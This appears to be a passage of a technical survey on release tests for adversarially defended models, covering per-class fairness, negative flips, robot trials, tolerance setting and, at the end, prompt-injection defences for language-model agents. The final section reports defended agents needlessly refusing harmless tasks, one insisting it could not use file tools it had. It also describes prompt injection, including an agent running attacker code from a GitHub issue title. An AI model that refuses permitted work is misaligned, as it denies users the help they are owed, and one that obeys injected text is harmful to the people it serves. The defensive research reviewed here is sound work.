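It is less clear whether the same happens to groups of people. In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) trained models to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Their undefended logistic regression predicted a high income for men more often than for women, by 19.0 percentage points, and adversarial training left this gap almost unchanged at 18.5. But among people who did have high incomes, the gap between the shares of men and women whom the model identified widened from 12.2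 to 17.3 points, although results varied by 4 to 5 points between runs. The attack used in training was also fairly mild. The survey *A.I. Robustness* (2022) describes text-classification experiments in which a defence against word substitutions made the treatment of groups more equal.

Rivas and Frank then forced the first gap down to 9.1 points. This reversed the second gap, and the model now identified high-earning women slightly more often than high-earning men. A release test for group fairness therefore has to specify its measure in advance, because a model can improve on one measure and get worse on another.

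The simplest way to help the worst-affected classes during training is to give more weight to classes with high error rates. Xu and colleagues' version measures each class's error on separate validation data and raises the class's weight if its error exceeds the average by more than a set margin. This reduced the worst class's clean error from 33.8% to 22.5%, while the average rose from 15.5% to 16.0%. They also tried training with larger alterations for the vulnerable classes, which improved robustness more than reweighting did.

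Later results are less encouraging. When Zhao and colleagues combined both techniques, clean accuracy on the worst class rose only from 63.9% to 64.6%, though its robust accuracy rose from 16.8% to 28.1%. They chose which stage of training to keep by its robust accuracy, which may partly explain the small clean gain. BAT, a method that accounts for how easily an attack can push images out of one class and into another, had the best clean accuracy in their comparison. It reached 86.7% on average and 72.3% on the worst class. Both figures were higher than with standard adversarial training, but worst-class accuracy was still 14 points below the undefended network's.

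A developer can't rely on training alone to prevent uneven losses, so the gate should test each important class as a separate slice.

### New mistakes on old inputs

Even if every class keeps its accuracy, users may notice that the new model gets things wrong that the old one got right. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, give the example of photo software that starts to mislabel pictures it used to label correctly. They call such a case a negative flip, and define the negative flip rate as

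$$\mathrm{NFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big(\hat y_i^{\text{old}} = y_i \ \text{ and }\ \hat y_i^{\text{new}} \neq y_i\big),$$

where $\hat y_i$ is a model's answer to input $i$, $y_i$ is the correct answer, and $\mathbf{1}$ counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

The accuracy loss is the rate of negative flips minus the rate of positive flips, which are old mistakes that the new model corrects. In the worked example with 10,000 images, these rates were 4.0% and 2.5%, so the loss was 1.5 points. It would also have been 1.5 points with 11.5% negative and 10.0% positive flips.

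Some flips occur without any defence. Yan and colleagues compared two ResNet-152 networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Both reached 78.3% accuracy on ImageNet but differed on 10.4% of the images, which implies a negative flip rate of about 5.2% if the flips were evenly split. A developer could train a second undefended network and count its flips to find out how many come from adversarial training.

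Yan and colleagues reduce flips by adding a term to the ordinary loss that keeps the new model's output scores close to the old model's:

$$L\big(y, f(x)\big) + \lambda\big[\alpha + \beta\,\mathbf{1}(\hat y^{\text{old}} = y)\big]\cdot \tfrac12\big\|f(x) - f^{\text{old}}(x)\big\|^2.$$

The weight $\alpha$ applies to every training input, and $\beta$ adds weight to those the old model got right. The new model can therefore depart more freely from the old one's mistakes. For a small network on ImageNet, the method lowered the negative flip rate from 6.4% to 2.4%, while the overall error rose only from 30.3% to 30.5%. Averaging many networks lowered the flip rate further, to 1.7%, but required about sixteen times as many parameters.

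A new model may also resist more attacks overall and still fail on an image that its predecessor classified correctly under every attack tried. Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues call this a robustness negative flip in *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024). They simulated updates by replacing one defended CIFAR-10 model with another, using seven models from RobustBench. Even when the new model had higher robust accuracy, roughly 2% to 6% of the test images were robustness negative flips. They ran the attack separately against each model, so the flips do not depend on an attacker reusing adversarial images made for the old one.

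Their remedy, robustness-congruent adversarial training (RCAT), starts from the more robust new model $f^{\text{src}}$ and fine-tunes it to minimize

$$\sum_i \max_{x_i'} \Big[\gamma L\big(y_i, f(x_i')\big) + \alpha D\big(f(x_i'), f^{\text{src}}(x_i')\big) + \beta\,\mathbf{1}\big(\hat y^{\text{old}}(x_i') = y_i\big)\, D\big(f(x_i'), f^{\text{old}}(x_i')\big)\Big].$$

Here $x_i'$ is an altered version of image $i$, $D$ is half the squared distance between two models' output scores, and the three weights add up to 1. The first term rewards correct answers under attack. The second keeps the model's output scores close to the new model's, and the third keeps them close to the old model's on attacked images that the old model got right.

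Angioni and colleagues tested this on ten updates that improved both clean and robust accuracy and caused the most robustness negative flips. The averages of their results are:

| Update method | Clean accuracy (%) | Negative flips (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Robustness negative flips (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the old model with the new one | 87.9 | 2.9 | 60.8 | 4.9 |
| Positive-congruent training | 92.6 | 1.3 | 45.7 | 16.0 |
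| The same, with attacked images | 90.5 | 1.7 | 56.4 | 7.1 |
| RCAT | 89.6 | 1.9 | 60.5 | 4.7 |

Positive-congruent training on clean images gave the highest clean accuracy and the fewest negative flips, but it undid much of the defence against adversarial attacks. In the worst case, it raised clean accuracy from 87.1% to 94.7% and lowered robust accuracy from 59.4% to 16.0%. A release test based on clean accuracy and negative flips would have ranked that model higher.

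RCAT avoids this damage and reduces ordinary negative flips by a third, but it does little about the robustness negative flips that motivated it. Their rate fell only from 4.9% to 4.7%, a difference of about four of the 2,000 test images, and it rose in three of the ten updates. Angioni and colleagues acknowledge that the method mitigates the problem but doesn't prevent it.

A gate can limit negative flips directly by requiring the upper confidence bound on their rate to stay below a separate tolerance. In the worked example, that bound is about 4.3%. The gate should count flips relative to the incumbent, even if it measures accuracy loss against an undefended baseline, because users only notice mistakes that are new to them.

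### Harm to the whole system

A model is often one part of a machine, and a loss that looks modest on a test set may make the machine useless. Lechner and others concluded in 2021 that adversarial training reduced robots' overall performance by more than the added robustness was worth. In a 2022 follow-up, *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues trained 456 models for three tasks to test whether larger networks, vision transformers and better training methods had changed this.

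In the first task, a network steered a simulated car by predicting the curvature of the road from camera images. Lechner and colleagues trained five kinds of network with attack limits from 0 to 8 levels of colour, ran each one 400 times, and counted how often the car left the road. Half the runs used summer and winter scenes like those in training. Most of the undefended networks completed all 200 of these runs without a crash, but no network trained against the stronger attacks could drive safely. The other half used autumn and night scenes, which were absent from the training data, and in these runs adversarial training made every kind of network considerably worse. Strong adversarial training did less harm to larger networks and transformers, but the undefended networks still drove best overall.

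The runs contained no attacks, so they measure the harm the defence does to normal driving but not the harm it might prevent. Whether the defence is worth using depends on how often someone would attack the car, but a car that crashes on an ordinary summer road is unusable even if it resists every attack.

The second task was to recognize hand gestures that switch a robot's following mode on and off. Earlier trials on the physical robot had suggested that a network needs more than 90% accuracy on validation images for acceptable performance. Lechner and colleagues collected 459 new images to estimate accuracy in real use:

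| Network and training | Clean accuracy, new images (%) | Robust accuracy, validation images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, undefended | 93.5 | 2.3 |
| ResNet50, attack limit 2 | 76.0 | 55.3 |
| ResNet50, attack limit 8 | 51.8 | 60.7 |
| ViT-Small, undefended | 94.1 | 0.8 |
| ViT-Large, undefended | 85.9 | 20.8 |
| ViT-Large, attack limit 8, with AWP | 88.9 | 89.7 |

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) alters a network's weights as well as its inputs during training. The ViT-Large defended with AWP had a higher clean accuracy than the undefended ViT-Large, so it would pass a gate that compared it only with its undefended version. But it was still 5.2 points less accurate than the undefended ViT-Small, which a developer unconcerned about attacks would probably choose. Several ResNets trained with AWP fell to about 42% accuracy, roughly what a network would get by always answering "idle",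 the most common class.

In the third task, networks guided a robot using a laser scanner. Some underwent a related kind of training that guarantees the robot will not drive forward into an obstacle. Experience with the physical robot suggested that it needed at least 80% accuracy. Ordinary training reached about 85%, but no network with the guarantee exceeded 79%, and those with the strictest version of it reached 51% to 54%.

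Lechner and colleagues conclude that the newer methods help but that the loss of accuracy still outweighs the gain in robustness. The driving and laser-scanner results support this well. The gesture results are more mixed, because the best defended transformer lost 5 points of clean accuracy but became much more robust. The attack used to measure robustness was fairly weak, so the true robust accuracy may be lower.

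For a robot, the release test should include trials of the complete system, with limits on crashes or failed tasks. Detecting rare failures takes many trials. If a car completes 200 runs without a crash, its crash rate could still be as high as about 1.5% per run, at 95% confidence.

### Changes nobody tested for

Slices, flips and system trials all require someone to know what to test. *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026) proposes a check for changes in areas where the developer has no labelled data and expects no change.

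Before training, the developer declares which inputs the update should affect, for instance "medical questions". This region $E$ is the declared change envelope. The developer publishes a hash of the declaration, a short code that would no longer match if anyone edited the text, so nobody can redraw the envelope after seeing the results. After training, the incumbent $f_0$ and the candidate $f_1$ both process a sample of real inputs. The leakage is the share of decisions that differ outside the envelope:

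$$\lambda(E) = \Pr\big[f_0(x) \neq f_1(x)\ \big|\ x \notin E\big].$$

The check works on unlabelled inputs because it only compares the two models. The developer sets a limit on leakage, and a sequential test certifies the update once the data rule out leakage above that limit. With a limit of 2% and an error rate of 5%, the test needs 172 inputs to certify an update that changes nothing outside its envelope. If the true leakage is 1%, it typically needs about 1,070. The developer also has to report how much of the traffic the envelope covers, because an envelope that contains every input guarantees zero leakage no matter what the update changes.

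A limit on all disagreement, as in DISCERN's label-free check, would not work for an update that is meant to change some answers. In one update, Usama and Qadir trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions. This changed 22.1% of its answers to medical questions, which made up 18.4% of the test traffic, so the intended changes alone affected 4.1% of all inputs.

The same update changed 9.9% of the answers to non-medical questions. Accuracy on those questions rose by 1.1 points, so the update would have passed a test of average accuracy. But 7.7% of the answers switched between right and wrong, which means about 4.4% became right and 3.3% became wrong. The other changes replaced one wrong answer with another. Rerunning the unchanged model in different batches altered only 0.7% of its answers, so numerical noise explains very few of the changes.

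Another update was meant to make the model classify science and technology news as business. About 90% of the decisions it changed were unrelated to news. The training questions always listed the answers in the same order, so the model had partly learned to prefer the letter C. Shuffling the answers reduced leakage from 21.8% to 7.9%.

Usama and Qadir reduced leakage further by "anchoring" the update, which means penalizing it during training when its answers differ from the incumbent's on a set of unlabelled prompts. This cut leakage by a factor of three to seven for medical, legal and shuffled news updates that trained a small set of added weights. Anchored updates could pass a 5% limit with a few hundred to a few thousand inputs, though one of two models lost part of its small medical gain.

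The certificate covers only where a model changed, so improvements outside the envelope also count as leakage. It also requires outputs that are easy to compare. In open-ended chat, processing the same prompts in different batches changed the substance of 11% to 21% of the unchanged model's replies, and no update passed.

None of these updates involved adversarial training. To apply the idea to a defended model, a developer could declare that only decisions on attacked inputs should change, and count every changed decision on clean inputs as leakage. But on real traffic, the developer would need to recognize attacked inputs, which is difficult if the alterations are invisible.

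### Why use a single average at all?

The average is easy to explain and counts every test input equally. With a rule for each class, one small class can block an update that helps nearly everyone, and protecting that class in training can lower overall accuracy. In a defended network, Benz and colleagues' reweighting narrowed the gap between the worst class and the average from about 30 points to about 10, but it lowered average accuracy from 78.9% to 75.0% and robust accuracy from 48.8% to 40.2%. In an ordinary network, giving the hardest class fifty times the normal weight raised its accuracy from 83.7% to 93.1% but lowered overall accuracy from 92.9% to 80.2%.

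An average over a fixed test set is also harder to manipulate than results on slices the developer chooses. A developer who chooses the slices can combine a class that lost a lot of accuracy with one that lost little. In Xu and colleagues' results, accuracy on cats fell 23.5 points, but accuracy on a slice with equal numbers of cats and cars would have fallen only 13.9. The developer can still influence the average by choosing the mix of test inputs, but outsiders can check that single choice against the traffic the model receives.

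Testing the average loss also takes far less data than testing the loss in each class. In the worked example, the defended model had a true loss of 1.5 points and needed about 16,000 images for an 80% chance of passing a 2-point limit on the average. If each of ten classes had the same true loss and the same limit, the model would need about 16,000 images of each class to have an 80% chance of passing on that class alone.

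A release test can limit both the average loss and the loss in each class without needing too many test images if the limit for each class is looser. If the developer keeps the 2-point limit for the average but allows each class to lose up to 5 points, this model would pass all ten class tests about 97% of the time with 1,000 images per class. A model that had lost 20 points in one class would almost never pass.

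## How should the tolerance be set?

The tolerances of 2 and 5 points in the examples above are illustrations, and a developer setting a real one needs a reason for the number. A tolerance set too low blocks defences that would prevent more harm than they cause, while one set too high lets through models that harm ordinary users more than an attacker would have.

### Fixed tolerances in published work

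Researchers have used limits of 1, 2 and 5 points, but for defences other than adversarial training. These defences either remove backdoors or destroy malicious code hidden in a model's weights. In both cases the defender repairs a finished model and wants to stop before the repair does too much damage.

Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, stop a backdoor defence once it lowers accuracy by more than 2 points. They give the example of a model falling from 95% to 93% but do not derive the limit, and they knew of no other paper on backdoor defences that stated one. Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) use the same limit in *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, and *LoRA as Oracle* allows 5 points, but neither paper gives a reason. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) stops pruning a network once clean accuracy has dropped by more than 5%, because too much pruning would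 make the model unusable, but gives no reason for choosing 5% over another limit.

The 1-point limit comes from *GrayShield* (Foundjem, Chuang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method that overwrites the least significant bits of a model's weights. The paper calls the limit a practical threshold, but a figure in its supplement uses a budget of 0.25%. The tests used 512 examples, so the two limits are only about four examples apart. If the original and repaired models differed in correctness on 2% of the examples, a non-inferiority test would add a full point to the measured loss, so even a repair with no measured loss would fail.

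The choice of limit affects what researchers conclude about a defence. Schneider and colleagues had to weaken one defence to stay within 2 points, and they found that how much of the backdoor the defences remove varies roughly linearly with the accuracy a defender is willing to lose. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) found in *SoK*, a review of backdoor defences, that evaluation practices are not standardized.

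A fixed limit also doesn't depend on what the defence achieves. When the method in *LoRA as Oracle* mistakenly repaired healthy models, they lost 2.7 points on average and 4.7 at worst. All of these repairs were within the 5-point limit, although there was no backdoor to remove. In the closely matched comparisons above, adversarial training lowered accuracy by 8 to 22 points, so all the adversarially trained models would fail even the 5-point limit, however much robustness they had gained.

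### Weighing the loss against the gain

A better tolerance would depend on how much harm the defence prevents. Suppose that it lowers clean accuracy by $a$ points and raises accuracy under attack by $r$ points. Let $p$ be the attack share, which is the fraction of inputs in use that come from an attacker, and let an error under attack cost $k$ times as much as an ordinary error. Per 100 inputs, the defence adds $(1-p)a$ ordinary errors and prevents $pr$ errors under attack. It pays if

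$$kpr > (1-p)\,a, \qquad\text{which means}\qquad p > \frac{a}{a+kr}.$$

With $a = 5$, $r = 60$ and equally harmful errors, the break-even attack share is 5/65, or 7.7%. At that share, 77 of every 1,000 inputs are attacks, and the defended model gets about 46 more of them right but about 46 more of the 923 ordinary inputs wrong. If an error under attack is ten times as harmful, the break-even share falls to 0.8%.

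The formula also shows what a fixed tolerance assumes. For a defence that gains 60 points under attack, a model that loses exactly the permitted amount is worth releasing only if the attack share is above these values:

| Tolerance | Errors under attack cost the same | Ten times as much | A hundred times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1.6% | 0.17% | 0.02% |
| 2 points | 3.2% | 0.33% | 0.03% |
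| 5 points | 7.7% | 0.83% | 0.08% |

Any of the three tolerances could be right for some product. To find the largest loss worth accepting, a developer can solve the inequality for $a$:

$$a < \frac{kpr}{1-p}.$$

When attacks are rare, this is close to $kpr$. A developer then needs to know only the product of $k$ and $p$, because attacks that are ten times rarer but ten times as harmful justify almost the same tolerance.

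Many real defences do worse than the example. If an undefended network misclassifies every attacked input and all errors are equally harmful, the break-even share is about 15% for the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues and about 60% for the vision transformer that Wang, Ding and Wang trained on Tiny ImageNet.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, made the same calculation for an ImageNet defence called ALP, treating all errors as equally bad, and found a break-even share of 7.1%. The undefended model was the best choice below that share, and ALP was the best above it. A second defence, M-PGD, had higher clean accuracy than ALP but was not the best choice at any attack share.

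A gate with a fixed tolerance can accept the wrong model in such a case. Suppose the undefended model has 95% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. One defended candidate has 90% clean and 60% robust accuracy, and a second has 92% clean and 20% robust accuracy. A 3-point tolerance rejects the first candidate and accepts the second. But if all errors are equally harmful, the second is never the best of the three models. It beats the undefended model only when more than 13% of inputs are attacks, and at that level the first candidate is much better than both.

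At the other extreme, Carlini and colleagues point out that any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable if attacks are very unlikely and errors under attack are not very harmful. In the formula, the permitted loss also approaches zero as the attack share does. Both conditions matter. With an attack share of 0.1%, a defence that gains 60 points justifies a loss of only 0.06 points if errors are equally harmful with or without an attack, but 6 points if an error under attack is a hundred times worse.

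### Problems with the formula

The attack share is usually unknown, especially for a new product. Goodfellow notes that it may also depend on the model, because attackers may prefer vulnerable targets. Suppose that 6% of inputs to the undefended model in the example above are attacks, which is below the break-even share of 7.7%. If the share stays at 6% once the model is defended, the 5-point loss of clean accuracy outweighs the gain in robustness, and total errors rise from 10.7% to 11.8%. If most attackers give up and the share falls to 1%, total errors instead fall to 10.3%, and the defence is worthwhile.

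Attackers can also search for one input that works and send it repeatedly. The gain $r$ doesn't account for this, because it is an average over test images. A defended model with 60% robust accuracy still fails on 40% of images under attack. If the attacker can use any of those, the practical gain may be close to zero, in which case no attack share would justify the loss of clean accuracy.

*The Adaptive Arms Race* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2023) studies attackers who see only a model's final answers and use reinforcement learning to adapt their attack to the defence. These attackers got past adversarially trained models and a leading defence that looks for suspiciously similar queries. The paper concludes that the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy can be measured reliably only against an attacker who adapts. A weak test attack makes $r$ too large and the break-even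 share too low. If a better attack cuts the gain in the first example from 60 points to 30, the break-even share rises from 7.7% to 14.3%.

A single cost ratio is also too simple, because ordinary errors differ in cost. For a malware detector, missing a malicious program is usually worse than blocking a harmless one. Suppose a missed program costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, and every successful attack is a missed program. If the five extra errors per 100 ordinary inputs were all false alarms, a defence with $a = 5$ and $r = 60$ would break even at an attack share of 0.4%. If one of the five were a missed program, the five together would cost as much as 24 false alarms, and the break-even share would be 2.0%. A developer who can estimate these costs should use the change in average cost in place of $a$ and $kr$.

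These problems make the formula unreliable for setting a precise tolerance, but it can still be used to rule out bad ones. A developer may not know whether the attack share is 0.01% or 0.1%, but either figure is far too low to justify a 5-point loss in clean accuracy if errors under attack are no worse than other errors.

### How drug trials set the margin

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they choose the margin for a non-inferiority test of a new drug against an old one. They mostly use such tests when a disease is serious and an effective treatment exists, because giving some patients a placebo would then be unethical. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), guidance from the US medicines regulator, derives this margin in two steps:

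- $M_1$ is the whole benefit of the old drug over a placebo, estimated from earlier trials. A new drug that loses this much may have no effect at all.
- $M_2$ is the largest loss that is clinically acceptable. It is a matter of medical judgement, but it can never be larger than $M_1$.

The guidance illustrates this with reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. Earlier trials had found that streptokinase, an established drug, lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points, with a lower confidence bound of 2.1 points. The FDA used the more cautious figure of 2.1 as $M_1$ and decided that a new drug should keep at least half of this benefit, which gave a margin of 1.05 points. The reteplase trial ruled out an increase in the death rate larger than this margin, and the drug reached the market.

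A developer could set a tolerance in the same way, although applying a medical method to software is an inference. Suppose an old model has 91% clean accuracy, its undefended successor has 95%, and the lower confidence bound on the improvement is 3.6 points. A defended version that lost 3.6 points might be no better on ordinary inputs than the old model. If the defended version has to keep at least half of that 3.6-point improvement, the tolerance is 1.8 points.

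Setting the tolerance is in one respect easier for AI developers than for drug researchers, because a developer can run the old model on the new test set. In a trial without a placebo group, drug researchers have to assume that the old drug works as well as it did in earlier trials.

A badly run trial can make two drugs look more alike than they are, which makes a non-inferiority test easier to pass. Wrong labels can have the same effect when two models are compared. If a fifth of the labels in a ten-class test set are wrong at random, a true accuracy loss of 2.5 points is measured as about 1.9 points, so the model may pass a 2-point limit.

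The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) warns that keeping a fixed fraction of the benefit does not in itself justify a margin clinically. If the old drug has a very large effect, losing half of it could be terrible for patients. Likewise, if a new model improved accuracy by 40 points, few users would accept a 20-point loss just because half the improvement remained. The draft also rejects setting an "arbitrary achievable margin" when a trial of realistic size can't rule out a relevant loss. A developer with a small test set should therefore collect more data or admit that the test is inconclusive, rather than raise the tolerance until the model passes.

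The two regulators differ on whether other advantages can justify a wider margin, which matters here because adversarial training trades some accuracy for robustness. The FDA allows a larger $M_2$ if the new drug has been shown to have an important advantage, such as greater safety. The European Medicines Agency does not accept an assumed advantage as a reason to plan a trial with a wider margin. It prefers researchers to test the advantage separately and then weigh it against any loss of efficacy.

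The European caution seems right for robustness, since a stronger attack can make an apparent gain disappear. But a developer could still let the tolerance depend on robustness by fixing a rule in advance instead of a number. The rule might, for example, set the tolerance at half the break-even loss, using a cautious estimate of $r$ from an attack tailored to the defence. With an attack share of 1%, a cost ratio of 10 and a gain of at least 45 points, the break-even loss is 4.5 points and the tolerance is 2.3. A model that loses 2.3 points keeps half of the defence's expected benefit. The developer also has to fix the attack share and cost ratio in advance, because inflating either would let almost any model pass.

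### Absolute and relative tolerances

A tolerance can limit the loss in percentage points, the loss as a share of the original accuracy, or the increase in errors. A gate can also set a minimum accuracy, as *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) does when it chooses a setting that keeps clean accuracy above a threshold such as 92%. The table shows the lowest clean accuracy that would pass under each rule:

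| Undefended accuracy | Lose at most 2 points | Lose at most 2% of accuracy | At most 25% more errors | Minimum of 92% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97.0% | 97.0% | 98.8% | 92.0% |
| 95% | 93.0% | 93.1% | 93.8% | 92.0% |
| 70% | 68.0% | 68.6% | 62.5% | Cannot pass without improving |

The first two rules are almost the same for accurate models, but the limit on errors is very different. A 2-point loss of accuracy triples the errors of a model with 99% accuracy but raises those of a model with 70% accuracy by only 7%.

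If every additional error does the same harm, a limit in percentage points is the natural choice, and the cost formula also gives a limit of this kind. A limit on the relative increase in errors makes more sense when people have to correct the mistakes, because three times as many could overwhelm them. A minimum accuracy suits systems that stop working below a certain level, such as the gesture-controlled robot that needed about 90%. With that minimum, a model could still fall from 99% to 92% and pass, so a developer can add a limit in percentage points.

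Drug trials use both absolute and relative margins. According to the FDA, antibiotic trials typically use absolute differences, while heart disease and stroke trials typically use a fraction of the risk reduction. The FDA adds that relative measures may be more stable when the underlying risk differs between groups of patients.

For slices of the test data, however, a relative limit on errors can be loosest for the groups that adversarial training harms most. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, adversarial training harmed cats most. The undefended network already made more errors on cats than on cars, so a limit of 25% more errors would allow a loss of 2.8 points on cats but only 0.5 points on cars. A limit in points would allow the same loss on both.

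The cost formula can also give each slice its own tolerance, because slices differ as much in the robustness they gain as in the clean accuracy they lose. In the same experiment, if the undefended network gets nothing right under attack and all errors count equally, the defence reduces total errors on ships when more than about 5% of inputs are attacked, but on cats only when more than 58% are.

Attackers may also target some slices and ignore others. For a slice that nobody attacks, the formula permits no loss of clean accuracy, because those users get no benefit from the defence. A developer might still release the model if the gains elsewhere are large enough, but then has to decide how much one group may lose for the sake of another. Expected cost alone cannot settle that, because it is a total over all groups.

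## What does adversarial training cost language models and agents?

Adversarial training can damage a language-model agent in ways that have no equivalent in an image classifier. A classifier gives each input one label, while an agent carries out a task over several steps, calling tools such as an email search or a web browser and using what they return to decide what to do next. An agent damaged by adversarial training may, for example, refuse a harmless request or stop halfway through a task.

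### Attacks hidden in text

The usual attack on agents is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in text, such as a web page, an email or a tool's output, that the agent will read while working for someone else. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident on GitHub, a site for sharing code. An attacker opened an issue with a specially written title, and a coding agent read the title and ran the attacker's code.

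Threat models for image attacks limit how much the attacker can change the image. In prompt injection, the attacker can write almost anything, but only in text that comes from outside, not in the user's request or the developer's instructions. Many defences use this boundary. The software around the model labels each piece of text as trusted or untrusted, and the model is trained to follow only the instructions in trusted text. It still has to read the untrusted text, which contains the prices, files and search results needed for the task.

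For an agent, the equivalent of clean accuracy is benign completion, the share of tasks it completes when nobody attacks. A second measure is the needless refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the model declines. Robustness is harder to summarize because an agent that does nothing gets a perfect score on the usual measure, the attack success rate, which is the share of attacked tasks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter that cut one agent's attack success rate from 39.5% to 16.1%, but the share of attacked tasks that the agent completed also fell, from 64.0% to 42.9%.

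### How SecAlign, Meta-SecAlign and SecPO train a model

SecAlign is a widely studied defence against prompt injection. It starts with a public collection of instructions, each with some data to apply it to. Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, give an example in which the instruction asks for a recipe and the data is the word "Omelette". Training then has three steps:

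1. Pick another instruction at random, such as a question about the origins of yoga, and add it to the end of the data.
2. Pair this altered input with a desirable response, which is the omelette recipe, and an undesirable one, which is an answer about yoga.
3. Change the model's weights so that it favours the desirable response over the undesirable one.

The third step uses a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). It measures a model's preference $M$ as the log-probability that the model gives to the desirable response minus the log-probability that it gives to the undesirable one. Training then minimizes

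$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[M_\theta(\tilde x) - M_0(\tilde x)]\big).$$

Here $\tilde x$ is the altered input, $M_\theta$ is the preference of the model in training, and $M_0$ is the preference of the undefended model. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss shrinks as the model's preference for the desirable response grows relative to the undefended model's.

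SecAlign always puts the injected instruction at the end of its training examples, so the model learns to ignore whatever instruction comes last. In an agent, the developer's instructions usually come first and the user's request comes last, so the model ignores the user. In one example, a user asked the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust a rent payment, and the defended model returned an empty reply.

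Meta-SecAlign makes two changes to SecAlign's training. It puts about half of the injections at the beginning of the data, and it uses the undefended model's own answers as the desirable and undesirable responses. SecAlign took its responses from an older dataset, so training also pushed the model towards another model's style. With both changes, Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, completed 84.5% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a set of 97 tool-use tasks in office work, banking, travel and messaging. With either change alone, it completed only 15.5%. The attack success rate stayed at or below 1.9% in all three cases. Most of the damage therefore came from avoidable features of the training data rather than from a conflict between completing tasks and resisting these attacks.

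Neither method adapts its attacks to the model, because the injections are fixed before training starts. SecPO does adapt them during training, much as PGD training does for images. For each training example, a second language model proposes eight versions of the injection. The model in training responds to all eight, and a third model scores how far each response follows the injected instruction. The algorithm keeps the highest-scoring version and repeats the process for 30 rounds, or 240 attempts per example, before it updates the weights. Training Llama-3.1-8B this way took 18 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors.

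SecPO also changes the loss. Where DPO asks how the undefended model would respond to the *altered* input, SecPO asks how it would respond to the clean input $x$:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[M_\theta(\tilde x) - M_0(x)]\big).$$

Suppose, in a made-up example, that training has brought the model to the point where it gives the recipe and the yoga answer equal probability under attack. On the same input, the undefended model gives the yoga answer a log-probability 20 units higher than the recipe's. With $\beta = 0.1$, the expression inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss is $0.1 \times 20 = 2$, so the pressure to improve further has dropped to about 12% of its maximum, although the model is still as likely to follow the attacker's instruction as the user's. On the clean input, the undefended model gives the recipe a log-probability that is, say, 100 units higher than the yoga answer's. The expression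 in the SecPO loss is therefore $0.1 \times (-100) = -10$, and the pressure is still almost at its maximum.

To save computation on a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, Chen and colleagues reused the injections from the Llama run. Those attacks were strong, but they targeted Llama rather than Qwen.

### The Autonomy Tax

Li and Zhao (2026), in *The Autonomy Tax*, report the most alarming losses. They trained two small open models with SecAlign and with StruQ, an older defence that puts instructions and outside text between separate markers. They then ran the models on the 97 AgentDojo tasks, with at most ten steps per task:

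| Model | Defence | Valid action at first step (%) | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 96.9 | 86.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | StruQ | 22.7 | 80.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | SecAlign | 52.6 | 63.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta-SecAlign | 94.8 | 85.6 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 97.9 | 50.5 |
| Mistral-7B | StruQ | 23.7 | 14.4 |
| Mistral-7B | SecAlign | 53.6 | 1.0 |

SecAlign lowered task completion by 22.7 points on Llama-3 and by 49.5 points on Mistral, where the defended agent completed only one task. In one case, a user asked the agent to find a quarterly report in a folder. The defended model replied that it could not work with file systems, although its instructions listed tools for doing so. The software prompted it to try again, but it kept refusing until it ran out of steps.

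Li and Zhao added an attack-like phrase to each tool output with a probability of 30%, to test whether such words alone would disrupt the defended models. The tasks were therefore not entirely benign. An agent that reads five tool outputs has an 83% chance of meeting at least one of these phrases, so some of the later failures may be reactions to them. But the phrases can't explain refusals at the first step, before the agent has seen any tool output. SecAlign models refused 46% to 47% of tasks at that step.

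The training data may explain those refusals. In Li and Zhao's version of SecAlign, the desirable response to an injection is often a refusal, such as a statement that the model cannot execute instructions from file contents. In the original SecAlign, the desirable response carries out the user's task and ignores the injection. A model that learns to refuse suspicious requests may well start refusing harmless ones too, but this is an effect of the responses Li and Zhao chose and not necessarily of SecAlign itself.

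The completion rates are probably too high. In every row, the share of completed tasks and the share that ran out of steps add up to 100%, so apparently no agent ever finished with a wrong answer, which is hard to believe of models this small. If the undefended Llama-3-8B really completed 86.6% of AgentDojo tasks, it would beat GPT-5, which completed 80.4% in Chen and colleagues' tests. The figures more likely count every task the agent declared finished. If so, they measure how often the defended agents got stuck but not how often they did the work correctly.

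The small loss of 1.0 points for Meta-SecAlign may also understate the loss from the defence. Li and Zhao compared its completion rate with that of the undefended Llama-3-8B, but Meta-SecAlign started from Llama-3.1-8B, a later model, and any improvement in that model could have offset part of the loss. When Li and Zhao labelled the tool outputs as untrusted, as Meta-SecAlign's developers intended, completion was 89.7%, which is 3.1 points above the same Llama-3-8B baseline.

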